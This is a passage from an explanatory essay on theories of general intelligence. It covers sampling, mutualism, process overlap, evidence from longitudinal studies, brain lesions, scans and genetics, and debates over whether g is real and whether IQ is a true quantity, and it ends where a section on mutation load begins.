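- Scanning a display and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
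- Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest, when it ought to remove elements that many tests use.

Eysenck (1987) was especially interested in reaction times and the brain's electrical responses, which are so simple that they should involve hardly any elements. Thomson's formula gives an estimate of how many they would have to involve to explain their correlations with intelligence. Deary, Der and Ford found a correlation of 0.31 for a one-button reaction task. If the intelligence test drew on every element, the reaction task would use about 10% of them (0.31 squared). The correlation for choosing among four buttons was 0.49, which would mean 24%. That seems a lot for such a simple task, but it is hard to refute the theory on these grounds because no one has counted the elements or can identify them.

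### Mutualism

Ecologists who measured several lakes might find that the ones with cleaner water also had more fish, more plants and a greater variety of both. A factor analysis would then give a general factor of lake quality. Few ecologists would explain this factor by a single "lake energy", because they know that the parts of a lake affect each other. van der Maas and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens as a child's mind develops. A better short-term memory helps a child work out better strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* gives two more such pairs, language and thinking, and performance and motivation.

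They borrowed their equation from the mathematics of animal populations. For each ability *i*,

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The left side is how fast the ability is growing. On the right, *x*ᵢ is its present level, *a*ᵢ sets its speed of growth, and *K*ᵢ is its limit, the level it would reach alone, given the person's biology. The first term makes the ability grow quickly and then flatten out as it nears that limit. The second term adds the help it gets from every other ability *j*, and the coupling *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength of that help. In the basic model, the couplings are the same for everybody, but the limits differ from person to person.

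Growth stops when the right side reaches zero. Cancelling what the two parts have in common leaves

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

or, for all the abilities at once in matrix form, *x*\* = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹*K*. An ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets. The speed of growth and the starting level have both dropped out.

Take two abilities, reasoning (1) and vocabulary (2), each with a coupling of 0.3 to the other. Then *x*₁ = *K*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + 0.3*x*₁, and solving the pair gives

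*x*₁ = (*K*₁ + 0.3*K*₂) ÷ 0.91
*x*₂ = (*K*₂ + 0.3*K*₁) ÷ 0.91

A boy with a limit of 10 for both reasoning and vocabulary reaches 14.3 on each. A girl with limits of 12 for reasoning and 10 for vocabulary reaches 16.5 and 14.9. They have the same limit for vocabulary, but hers ends up better because her reasoning helped it grow.

Now suppose that the two limits are independent across a population and vary equally. Each final score contains its own limit with a weight of 1 and the other limit with a weight of 0.3. The covariance of the scores is therefore 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the variance of each is 1² + 0.3² = 1.09 (the 0.91 affects both figures equally and cancels). The correlation is 0.6 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.55. For any coupling *m*, it is 2*m*/(1 + *m*²). People who are good at reasoning now tend to have large vocabularies, even though the calculation includes no common cause.

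With more abilities, much weaker couplings will do. At 0.05, two abilities would correlate at only 0.10. But when van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities, all coupled at 0.05, the correlations came out close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well. When they set the couplings to zero, the correlations vanished. They also put the abilities in four groups of four, with couplings of 0.08 inside a group and 0.02 between groups, and got four group factors with a general factor above them, much like a real battery. Some of the couplings could even be negative, as when learning chess takes time away from learning something else, and the correlations stayed positive on the whole. (Couplings can't be too strong, though. If they are, every ability grows forever.)

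In the mutualism model, people can get the same high score for different reasons. One person may have an exceptionally high limit for memory, and another an exceptionally high limit for language. A third may have no exceptionally high limits, but also no low ones, so this person's intelligence really is a lack of weaknesses.

The model also explains why, as the psychologist Nancy Bayley reported in 1949, test scores in the first three years of life had practically no correlation with scores at 18, while scores at 11 had a high one. The starting level drops out of the model's equation, so early differences are temporary, and the limits come to matter only as growth goes on. But this finding supports the model less than it seems to, because tests for babies consist largely of looking, grasping and babbling, and may measure something different from what later tests measure.

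The most doubtful part of mutualism is the claim that abilities help each other develop. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) calls it somewhat implausible that learning in one area does much for a very different one. Kovacs and Conway add that performance on simple mental tasks would correlate in adults if mutualism were right, but that it doesn't. They think mutualism better explains why abilities of the same kind cluster together than why vocabulary correlates with mental rotation.

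### Process overlap

In one of Kovacs and Conway's examples, a person has to continue the series 2, 4, 8 with 9, 12, 14 or 20. Nearly everyone thinks of 16 first, but it isn't an option. They have to drop the obvious rule and look for another while keeping the task in mind. The gaps are 2 and 4, so the next could be 6, which gives 14. The arithmetic is easy. People fail because they struggle to control their own thinking, and they need the same control to solve shape puzzles and word analogies.

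These controlling processes, which also include updating what one has in mind, are the executive functions that Anderson linked to growth during childhood. Kovacs and Conway propose that most tests require some of them, as well as the verbal, spatial or other skills the test is meant to measure. Burgoyne (2022) explains that group factors arise because tests with the same kind of content also share those special skills, so they correlate more strongly with each other than with other tests.

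Thomson added up his dice, so a good throw on one could make up for a bad throw on another. Kovacs and Conway add only within a domain, such as the verbal one. Between domains they multiply:

*P*(correct) = *P*(executive) × *P*(verbal) × …

Each *P* on the right is the chance of getting past one kind of demand, and equals *e*ˢ/(1 + *e*ˢ). *S* is a sum with one term for each process in the domain. Each term is the person's level minus the item's difficulty, multiplied by a number for how sharply the item separates people. The chance is 0.50 when *S* is 0, about 0.90 when *S* is 2.2, and about 0.30 when *S* is −0.85. Because the *P*s are multiplied together, being brilliant with words can't make up for losing track of the question.

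Four invented people show what follows. Each tries a verbal item and a spatial item that make the same executive demands.

| | Executive | Verbal | Spatial | Chance on verbal item | Chance on spatial item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Carla | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Dev | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Among these four, whoever is better with words is worse with shapes, so the two skills correlate at −1, but the chances of success on the two items correlate at +0.67. Carla is as good with words as Ana, but her weak executive processes limit her on both items and hide her verbal talent. The same difference in verbal skill gives Ana an advantage of 0.27 over Ben on the verbal item, but gives Carla an advantage of only 0.09 over Dev.

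Kovacs and Conway think there are several executive processes, which the table groups in a single column, and that no single one has to take part in every test. They therefore deny that the column is general ability under another name. Suppose there are three independent processes: suppressing, updating and switching. One test needs suppressing and updating, another needs updating and switching, and a third needs suppressing and switching. Every pair of tests has one process in common. If each score were the sum of its two processes, and all three processes varied equally, every correlation between tests would be 0.5. A factor analyst would then find a general factor, even though there is nothing that all three tests measure.

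The theory also deals with the objections to Thomson. Even a narrow test that uses few processes can have a high loading on *g* if it makes heavy executive demands. Repeating digits backwards needs executive control, while repeating them forwards mostly needs storage, which is why the two tasks correlate only modestly.

On this view, an IQ score is an index of several abilities, as Kovacs and Conway (2019) put it, and doesn't reflect a single general ability. People can still use the score to predict school results, but scientists looking for a general ability in the brain would not find one.

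### Following people over time

All these models can produce the same correlations, so the evidence to choose between them has to come from outside a single round of testing. Newer statistical methods don't remove this problem. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* describes network models, in which tests affect each other directly, with no underlying factor. These suit mutualism well, but van der Maas and colleagues showed that if every coupling is equal, their mutualism model implies the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Only some arrangements, such as abilities that help each other in a ring, produce correlations that no factor model can match.

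The theories predict different results when researchers test the same people again. Suppose two boys have the same reasoning score, but one knows far more words. If abilities help each other, the boy with more words should gain more in reasoning by the next test. In Cattell's theory, people invest fluid intelligence in learning, so good reasoning should lead to gains in vocabulary, but not the reverse. If one general ability drives both, they should grow together as that ability grows, and vocabulary should have no effect of its own on reasoning.

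Rogier Kievit and colleagues compared these predictions in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). They tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them an average of about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning on pattern puzzles, and those who reasoned better at the start gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted the data best of the three models.

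Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight, whom they tested three times. They also tried their method on simulated data in which one of the other theories was true. It favoured that theory almost every time, so the method didn't guarantee their result.

This is the best evidence for mutualism, but it covers only two abilities, and the researchers did not test whether changing people's vocabulary changed their reasoning. A good school might enlarge a child's vocabulary this year and improve her reasoning next year, and the figures would look as if one ability had helped the other. An experiment that taught words to some children and not to others would be more convincing. Even if one ability does help the other, this may only strengthen correlations that have another source.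 Kievit and colleagues allow for that when they write that the positive correlations may arise from mutualism "or be amplified" by it.

### Injured brains

Brain injuries provide crude evidence about the causes of intelligence. Some patients lose spatial abilities and keep verbal ones, and others have the reverse problem. Kovacs and Conway argue that this couldn't happen if people used the same ability for vocabulary and for mental rotation. Injuries can also separate fluid reasoning from learned knowledge. John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues found severe losses of fluid reasoning in patients with frontal lobe damage. Neuropsychologists had believed for years that such damage left IQ untouched, because the tests they gave relied mostly on what patients had learned long before.

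Duncan also worked on a 2010 study, led by Alexandra Woolgar, that compared the effects of brain damage in different places. According to Kovacs and Conway, losing a given amount of tissue in certain frontal and parietal regions went with a 6.5-point drop in fluid IQ, while losing the same amount elsewhere in the brain went with a one-point drop. Damage to each of those regions contributed separately to the loss. These results fit poorly with Thomson's original picture, in which tests draw on elements all over the brain and the location of damage shouldn't matter. They fit well with process overlap theory, which places a handful of separate executive processes in just those regions.

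It is less clear whether this refutes a general ability. Spearman's own model gives each test a specific part, and later models add group factors, so an injury could destroy a patient's spatial ability without affecting *g*. The case for *g* would be weaker if no injury ever lowered performance on every kind of test. The frontal and parietal injuries come closest to doing so. Patients with these injuries often keep their vocabulary, but they learned those words before the injury.

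In 2021, John Protzko and Roberto Colom judged the rival models by whether they could account for the effects of brain lesions. They argued that local damage to the cortex typically impairs particular abilities, so any acceptable model must allow one ability to fall without lowering the others that correlate with it. By that standard they favoured two very different models. One was Thomson's. In the other, a general factor and group factors act on the tests separately, as in the second description of the verbal and spatial tests in the discussion of Thurstone.

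Under mutualism, if abilities depend on each other throughout life, damage to one should slowly weaken the others. In the example with a coupling of 0.3, lowering the limit for reasoning by 2 would lower reasoning by 2.2 and vocabulary by about 0.7. But if abilities depend on each other only during childhood, as Kovacs and Conway understand the theory, an adult who lost one ability would keep the others intact. So an adult patient with one isolated loss is evidence against only the lifelong version of mutualism.

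### Brain scans and connections

If *g* had a single physical basis, general factors from different test batteries should be associated with the same parts of the brain. Johnson and colleagues found that such factors are statistically almost identical, but Haier and colleagues reported in 2009 that the grey matter associated with *g* depended partly on which tests they used to calculate it. Physical properties of the whole brain haven't been much better candidates for that basis. Kovacs and Conway cite work from 2012 in which one of the most promising, the condition of the white matter that connects distant regions, explained about 10% of the differences in *g*.

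Fluid reasoning has more consistent correlates in the brain. Pattern puzzles, letter series and verbal problems all tend to activate overlapping parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. Averaging scans across people could create this overlap artificially if different people used neighbouring spots for different tasks. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher ruled this out in 2013 by scanning people on seven tasks and finding the overlap inside individual brains.

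Studies of the connectome, the full map of the brain's connections, help explain why these regions turn up so often. Many of the regions are hubs, which link specialised parts of the brain that have few direct connections with each other. By 2016, several studies had found that people whose frontal and parietal hubs have stronger connections with the rest of the brain tend to score higher.

Both sides can cite this network as support. Haier and the psychologist Rex Jung had already proposed in 2007 that intelligence depends on a parieto-frontal network, and Krakauer counts theirs among the theories that give *g* a real cause. Kovacs and Conway answer that the network has many parts that do different things. It would help to know whether these parts vary independently, which would count against a general ability, or tend to be strong or weak together in the same person. If people with good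 suppression nearly always had good updating and switching too, because of some property of the whole network, it would be reasonable to call that property a general ability.

Brain scans could at least distinguish process overlap from sampling. In Thomson's sampling theory, the tests with the highest loadings on the general factor should activate the most brain tissue, wherever it is. In Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, a test's loading should depend on how much it involves particular brain regions.

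### Twins and genes

Genetic evidence can also help test whether *g* is a general ability. In some models, genes affect a general ability, which then affects performance on the tests. In others, genes affect each ability separately, and researchers get *g* by adding up the results. The two kinds of model predict different patterns of resemblance between identical and fraternal twins across a set of tests. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Fuerst (2025), in *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective From Four Large Genetically-Informative Samples*, report that earlier studies of this kind have mostly favoured the model in which genes work through *g*. *Comparing factor and network models of cognitive abilities using twin data* (2024) adds network models to the comparison.

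Woodley of Menie and colleagues used DNA in place of twins. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, in this case education and cognitive ability. They combined such scores into a single genetic variable in three American samples and one British one. Then they compared a model in which this variable acted on *g* directly, a model in which it acted only through the separate tests, and a model with both routes. The model with both routes fitted best in all four samples. Between 31% and 81% of the genetic effect on the tests passed through *g*.

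That range is too wide to rule out much. The polygenic scores came from research on broad outcomes like years of schooling, so they would favour variants that help with many things at once. Under mutualism, a variant that improved only memory would also help vocabulary grow a little, so its effect could look as if it had gone through a general ability. Still, if the genetic effects were simply separate, the model with no direct route to *g* should have done better than it did.

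### How defenders of *g* reply

Jensen thought *g* was something like the speed of the brain's operations, which would affect every ability without being one itself. Many of the arguments against *g* rest on the assumption that it is an ability people use, as they use their memory. Jensen pointed out that researchers could find a mental process by studying one person, but had to compare several people to find a factor. A patient who loses her sense of space has lost an ability, but the speed of her other mental operations could be unchanged, so isolated losses like hers don't refute Jensen's account. Researchers would still have to find the brain property behind *g*, and each candidate so far, including speed and white matter, accounts for only part of it.

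Rising test scores have led to a similar dispute. Kovacs and Conway cite gains of up to 15 IQ points in a generation on tests like Raven's Progressive Matrices, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic scores rose by two or three points in half a century. If a single ability had grown that much, all these scores should have risen sharply. Some defenders of *g* answer that it didn't grow, and that people only got better at particular kinds of test.

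*A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016), a commentary in the same journal issue, argues that Kovacs and Conway's theory amplifies *g* theory rather than opposing it. This argument has some merit. Kovacs and Conway report that working memory tasks, which depend heavily on executive processes, correlate positively with each other and give a general factor of their own. They explain that factor by overlap too. But if executive processes correlated even when tests measured them separately, that correlation would also need explaining, and a general executive ability would be one possible explanation.

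Phillip Ackerman, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, criticized both sides in a commentary on Kovacs and Conway's article. He asked how a theory of intelligence could be adequate if it covered only *g*, which accounts for about 40% of the differences in people's scores, and left out the other 60%. He also thought they had overlooked education and relied too much on abstract puzzles. In his own data from college students, a test of filling in missing words correlated at 0.62 with a composite of general ability, compared with 0.58 for Raven's Matrices and 0.55 for a battery of working memory tests. The gaps are small, and students are a select group. But filling in missing words takes knowledge of the language, and Ackerman thought most researchers would see only a modest overlap between that and working memory. If so, executive bottlenecks can't fully explain why scores on this test correlate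 with scores on other mental tests.

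## Whether g is real and whether it is a quantity

A psychologist who explains the general factor by sampling, mutualism or process overlap can still call *g* real, much as an economist can call a country's output real without believing in a substance called output. Gottfredson makes the stronger claim that *g* is a natural phenomenon, a recurring way in which people differ, which experts can neither create nor abolish by agreeing on a definition. Even people who agree that *g* is real may disagree about whether it comes in amounts, as height does. A person's place in a queue, for example, is real but gives only their position in an order, not an amount of anything.

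### Gould's charge of reification

Reification is the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. The average family is a handy abstraction, but nobody can knock on its door. Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, accused intelligence researchers of this mistake in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The main evidence for a general intelligence is a factor that researchers calculate from correlated test scores.
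2. Very different causes could produce those correlations. People might do well on most tests because they were born smarter, or because they had good schools, enough food and books at home.
3. Researchers can also describe the same correlations with other factors, without losing any information, and in some of these descriptions there is no general factor.
4. If a factor comes and goes with the choice of description, calculating it can't show that it is a thing in the head.
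5. So researchers have no right to treat *g* as a thing in the brain that each person has in some amount.

The two verbal and two spatial tests from the discussion of Thurstone show how this works when the factors themselves don't correlate. In one analysis, all four tests load 0.67 on a general factor, and the verbal tests load +0.39 and the spatial tests −0.39 on a second factor. An analyst may treat these factors as the axes of a graph and rotate them by 45 degrees. The verbal tests then load 0.75 on the first new factor and 0.20 on the second, and the spatial tests load 0.20 and 0.75. Both analyses reproduce every correlation between the tests, but only the first has a general factor.

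The general factor is still present in the small loadings. A verbal and a spatial test still correlate at 0.3, and the turned axes reproduce this through those loadings: 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.3. No choice of axes can remove a correlation that is in the scores. Gould thought that a general factor calculated from correlated group factors rarely accounts for more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests. John Carroll, who had re-analysed more of this data than anyone, complained that Gould underrated the factor. Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, estimated that it accounts for about half of what a typical test shares with the others.

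Gould and Carroll agreed on the main point more than they seemed to. Carroll accepted that factors aren't physical things, and that other research must confirm or reject the hypothesis that a factor is a cause. He denied that factor analysts generally thought otherwise, and compared factors to abstractions like mass and gravity. That comparison is too generous to *g*, because physicists can calculate the effect of doubling a mass, and nobody can do that for *g*. Jensen (1982) was ruder than Carroll. In *The Debunking of Scientific Fossils and Straw Persons*, he wrote that he thought Gould's book was an example of the ideological bias Gould set out to expose.

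Gould's argument works against inferring a brain mechanism directly from a factor, as Spearman was inclined to do with mental energy. It doesn't show that no mechanism exists. It also applies equally to verbal and spatial ability, because those factors too appear or disappear depending on how the axes are rotated.

Economics from the Top Down's *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* gives a different argument that general intelligence is a reification. It makes the familiar complaint that a general score depends on which tasks are chosen, but also argues that the number of tasks matters. If skills at different tasks are unrelated, people's strengths and weaknesses cancel out as more tasks are added. Over 100 unrelated tasks, people's averages would spread only a tenth as widely as their scores on one task, so nearly everyone would look equally intelligent.

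But scores on mental tests are correlated. If every pair of 100 tests correlated at 0.3, people's average scores across all 100 would spread about 55% as widely as their scores on one test, and adding a million more tests of the same kind would hardly change that. The essay's point that testers leave out a lot, such as athletic and artistic skill, is stronger.

### A summary or a cause

Psychologists call a variable latent if researchers have to infer it from scores because nobody observes it directly. *Latent variables* (Borsboom, 2009) opens with a warning from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner that the trouble starts as soon as people turn the adjective "able" into the noun "ability". The dispute continues, and according to Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), a prominent personality psychologist recently compared latent variables to the Easter bunny.

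Researchers can connect such a variable to the scores in two ways. In a reflective model, people's scores differ because they differ on the variable. In a formative model, researchers create the variable by combining the scores into an index. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates the formative model with socioeconomic status, which sociologists put together from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise raises someone's status on this index, not the other way round.

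An index can predict well without measuring a single real thing. Suppose doctors make an index of general health by adding up scores for the condition of people's hearts, lungs and joints, which are unrelated in this imaginary population. Suppose also that the number of days a person is fit for work depends equally on all three, and that luck matters as much as the three combined. Each score then correlates with days fit for work at 0.41, and the index correlates at 0.71. The index predicts far better than any of its parts, although it measures nothing in the body beyond those three parts.

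In real populations, smoking, poverty and age harm hearts and lungs together, so measures of health would also correlate positively and give a general factor. That wouldn't show that people have one organ or substance called health. Economic output similarly adds up haircuts, cars and surgery, and economists can use a sharp fall in it to predict job losses.

Curry (2021) notes in *g as bridge model* that, among psychological measures, only conscientiousness rivals *g* as a predictor of education, status and the complexity of people's jobs. That is a strong reason to take the scores seriously, but an index could predict these outcomes just as well without measuring a single real quantity.

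Borsboom and his co-authors think that psychologists who use the reflective model are committed to a real *g*. With that model, a psychologist can calculate the chance that a test has put two people, say John and Jane, in the wrong order, which assumes that there is a right order. This is a fair point about consistency, but weak evidence for a general ability. Economists can misjudge economic output too, but that doesn't make output a single cause.

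Edwin Boring, another Harvard psychologist, tried to avoid the question. In 1923 he wrote in *The New Republic* that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a narrow starting definition, to be used until research supplied a better one. Borsboom and colleagues describe a problem with treating it as final. If the questions define what a test measures, then questions A and B measure one thing, questions B and C measure another, and a test made of all three can't measure any one thing. Two different batteries could also never measure the same intelligence, so the near-perfect agreement that Johnson and colleagues found between the general factors of three batteries would be a coincidence.

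Boring's remark makes better sense if *g* is an index, because people do decide what goes into an index. Han van der Maas, who proposed mutualism, defended it on those grounds in 2014 with Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom, in an article called *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously.*

### Differences between people and the inside of one head

People say that Einstein couldn't have come up with *E* = *mc*² without his extraordinary intelligence, as if his intelligence had done some of the work. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the usual factor model can't support this, whatever its merits for comparing people:

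1. A cause and its effect must be able to vary together. If nothing ever changes, there is nothing to call a cause.
2. The model describes many people who each take the tests once, and gives each of them one fixed level of *g*.
3. Levels differ from one person to the next, so differences in *g* may cause differences in scores.
4. Einstein's own level doesn't vary, so the model contains no claim that it caused his answers.

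Borsboom and his co-authors think the obvious reply, that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent, only compares Einstein with someone else. They argue that we have no idea how to make him less intelligent without changing anything else about him. With height, Einstein can put on platform shoes and reach the same shelf as a taller man, so a difference between two people works in the same way as a change in one person.

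A pattern found across people doesn't always hold within each person. Good typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so across people speed goes with fewer mistakes. But when any one typist speeds up, they make more mistakes. Peter Molenaar and colleagues showed how far the two kinds of pattern can differ by simulating people whose minds had different structures. One person's performance varied over time along a single factor, another's along two, and so on. When they compared all these people at one moment, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, although it was wrong about most of them.

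Borsboom and his co-authors also imagine Einstein answering a test question where he must continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, tries out a few rules in working memory, remembers Fibonacci, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. He uses perception, memory and insight, but he never also uses his general intelligence. Two equally intelligent people might fail a question for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he can't picture a shape turning.

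Each person may still have a general ability, even though comparisons between people can't establish one, however often researchers repeat them. The three psychologists accept that a different conception of intelligence might apply within a person. Jensen's would, because the speed of a brain's operations is a property of that brain. Data on how one person changes may not settle the matter either. If intelligence is very stable, daily changes in someone's scores are mostly noise, and one would expect a general factor about as weak as the one found in the daily scores of 101 young adults.

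It is also odd to call *g* a cause of differences between people if it does nothing in any of them. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within people. Borsboom disputed parts of this argument in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2017) but granted that it shows what strong assumptions the models need. Anyone who says that *g* causes test scores should therefore explain what it does when a single person answers a question.

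### Kinds and bridges

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if its boundaries exist in nature and people only discover them. Gold is the usual example, since every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does. Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, asks whether intelligence could be a natural kind, and finds that it lacks the shared cause that such a kind needs. A single genetic disorder, phenylketonuria, can explain some people's low scores, but most low scores come from some mixture of genes, birth problems, poor nutrition, injury and schooling.

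Serpico then tries a looser theory by the philosopher Richard Boyd, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism usually keeps together. A tiger with three legs and no stripes is therefore still a tiger. Intelligence might be a cluster of mental processes that combine differently in different people, with no single process being essential. But calling intelligence a cluster doesn't identify the mechanism that holds it together. Serpico concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a kind at all.

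This is less damaging to *g* than it sounds, because height isn't a natural kind either. Height is a dimension along which people differ, and it has many causes, but nobody thinks it is unreal.

Curry thinks *g* is a poor model of both what people ordinarily mean by "smart" and the mind's mechanisms. He takes "smart" to mean better than others at solving the problems people care about, and he thinks *g* leaves out much of what various cultures count as intelligence. Nor does it match any mechanism that psychologists have found. Working memory is the best candidate, but it correlates at only 0.3 to 0.6 with *g* as a whole, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 with fluid reasoning alone.

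Curry thinks *g* isolates the parts of mental functioning that matter to what people value as intelligence. Wind chill similarly isolates what it is about the air that makes people cold, though it leaves out most of what a meteorologist knows about the air and doesn't describe how any particular person feels. Curry therefore expects *g* to predict success better than a direct measure of any mental process would, since employers and schools reward results and don't care about mental processes as such.

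That is an attractive way to explain the predictions, though a defender of general ability would also expect *g* to predict well. Curry's proposal mostly removes the assumption that *g* must be a mechanism if it exists at all. Curry (2025) goes further in *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds*, arguing that some mental phenomena exist even though they are neither mechanisms that cognitive scientists need nor part of an ideal version of everyday psychology.

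### Order, equal steps and a true zero

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how much their numbers mean:

- On an *ordinal* scale, such as the Mohs scale of hardness, only the order counts. Any other numbers in the same order would do.
- On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius, equal gaps stand for equal differences, but the zero is a convention.
- On a *ratio* scale, such as length in metres, there is also a true zero, at which there is none of the thing.

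"Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C; in Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. IQ isn't a ratio scale either. Suppose one person has an IQ of 140 and another has 70. On another scale psychologists use, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the same two people score about 77 and 30. The ratio between their scores changes from 2 to about 2.6, although their intelligence hasn't changed. An IQ of 0 is the point 6.7 standard deviations below the average, not an absence of intelligence.

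It is also doubtful that equal gaps in IQ represent equal differences in ability, because test-makers fit the scores to a bell curve however the underlying ability is distributed. A statistician could calculate an "income quotient" in the same way. If people earning £30,000, £60,000 and £120,000 were at about the 50th, 84th and 98th percentiles, they would score 100, 115 and 130. Both gaps would be 15 points, but the first would represent £30,000 and the second £60,000. We can check this because income is measured in pounds, but nobody has found a comparable unit for the ability behind IQ scores.

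This adds to the trouble with an IQ of 900, for which the human population is far too small. Extending the scale upward in equal steps anyway would require knowing how much ability each step represents. Suppose the average person has 100 units of ability. Each standard deviation might add 10 units or multiply the total by 1.1. Among humans the two rules are hard to tell apart, since someone three standard deviations above average has 130 units under the first and 133 under the second. At an IQ of 900 the figures are 633 and about 16,000. Both rules put every human in the same order, so their ranks can't be used to tell which is right, and an IQ of 900 doesn't stand for any particular amount of ability.

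(Stern's old ratio does give 900 a meaning. It is the IQ of a two-year-old who performs like an average 18-year-old, which would be astonishing in a toddler but not in an 18-year-old.)

### Michell's objection

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, thinks the problem goes deeper than IQ. In *Measurement in Psychology* (1999) and elsewhere he argues:

1. People can measure something in units only if the differences between its levels are amounts, so that one difference can equal another or be twice as big.
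2. Some things have an order but no such amounts, so whether intelligence has them is a question of fact.
3. Psychologists have mostly not investigated it. They adopted Stevens's definition of measurement, by which anyone who assigns numbers according to a rule is measuring.
4. They therefore have no grounds for saying that they measure intelligence, as opposed to putting people in order.

Length can be shown to be a quantity by laying two rods end to end, because their lengths add up. Two people with an IQ of 100 can't be combined into one person with an IQ of 200, but R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out indirect tests in 1964. Suppose success on a question depends on the person's ability plus the question's easiness, and both are quantities. If Maya does better on question 2 than Noor does on question 1, and Noor does better on question 3 than Owen does on question 2, then Maya must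 do better on question 3 than Owen does on question 1. This follows because Noor's ability and question 2's easiness cancel when the two comparisons are added. If ability and easiness could only be ranked, the conclusion could be false.

Michell hasn't shown that intelligence is not a quantity, and much of what psychologists do with IQ would still be valid if he had. An employer who wants to know which applicant will probably learn a job faster needs only the order of their scores. Correlations also change little when researchers moderately stretch part of a scale. His objection does apply to statements about *how much* more intelligent one person is than another, and to comparisons of a five-point gain at the bottom of the scale with a five-point gain at the top.

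### Scales from right and wrong answers

Carroll thought psychologists already had an answer to such doubts in item response models, which work with single questions instead of total scores. In the simplest one, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, a person with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

*P* = *e*^(*θ* − *b*) / (1 + *e*^(*θ* − *b*))

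Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. With one more unit of ability the chance is 73%, and with two more it is 88%. On any question, an extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so a unit means the same thing at every level of ability. The zero is arbitrary, because adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. If the model is right, psychologists have an interval scale.

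But they could rewrite the model without changing any of its predictions. They could measure a person's ability as *e*^*θ* instead of *θ*, where *e*^*θ* is the odds of success on a question of difficulty zero. Abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the steps are no longer equal. "Twice as able" now has a meaning, which is twice the odds of success on every question. Someone twice as able as a person with a 50% chance has a 67% chance, and someone twice as able as a person with a 90% chance has a 95% chance. People's answers fit both versions equally well, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

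A good fit doesn't even prove that there is an ability. Borsboom and colleagues mention a 1978 demonstration by R. Wood in which people's coin tosses, treated as answers to a test, fitted Rasch's model perfectly because everyone had the same "ability" at every coin.

Correlations also cannot show that people differ in degree rather than in kind. Suppose there are only two types of people, in equal numbers. On average, one type scores 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in vocabulary and 0.7 above it in arithmetic, and the other type scores equally far below. Within each type, the two scores are unrelated. The correlation over the whole population is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, the same as Spearman's model gives for a smoothly varying *g* with those loadings. Types this distinct would produce two humps in the distribution of vocabulary scores, but a researcher who looked only at the correlations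 would miss them.

Michell's own objection to Rasch's model is that its units depend on people being inconsistent. Carroll describes a person who tends to pass every task up to a certain difficulty and fail the harder ones. If people did this without exception, we could rank them by their answers but not tell how far apart they were. The model gets those distances from the exceptions, when someone misses an easy question or gets a hard one right. It is strange for a scale to lose its units when the test becomes more reliable.

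Rasch's model also requires all the questions to depend on one ability. That may be roughly true of a vocabulary test, but it isn't true of a varied battery with group factors, so a good scale for each test wouldn't provide a scale for *g*.

Some of the processes behind test scores may still be quantities. Curry points out that psychologists can measure a person's working memory capacity on a ratio scale, without comparing that person to anyone else. Someone who can keep eight digits in mind holds twice as many as someone who can keep four, but is not necessarily twice as intelligent.

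## Intelligence as freedom from genetic and developmental damage

Geneticists can count harmful mutations, at least in principle, and a person could have none. If people differ in intelligence mainly because they carry different numbers of these mutations, those differences come from a quantity with a true zero, which IQ lacks. Having zero mutations would also set a ceiling, since nobody can carry fewer. On the damage account, then, intelligence is literally the absence of stupidity. The account can be tested because it predicts which DNA differences should go with low scores.

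### Mitchell's argument

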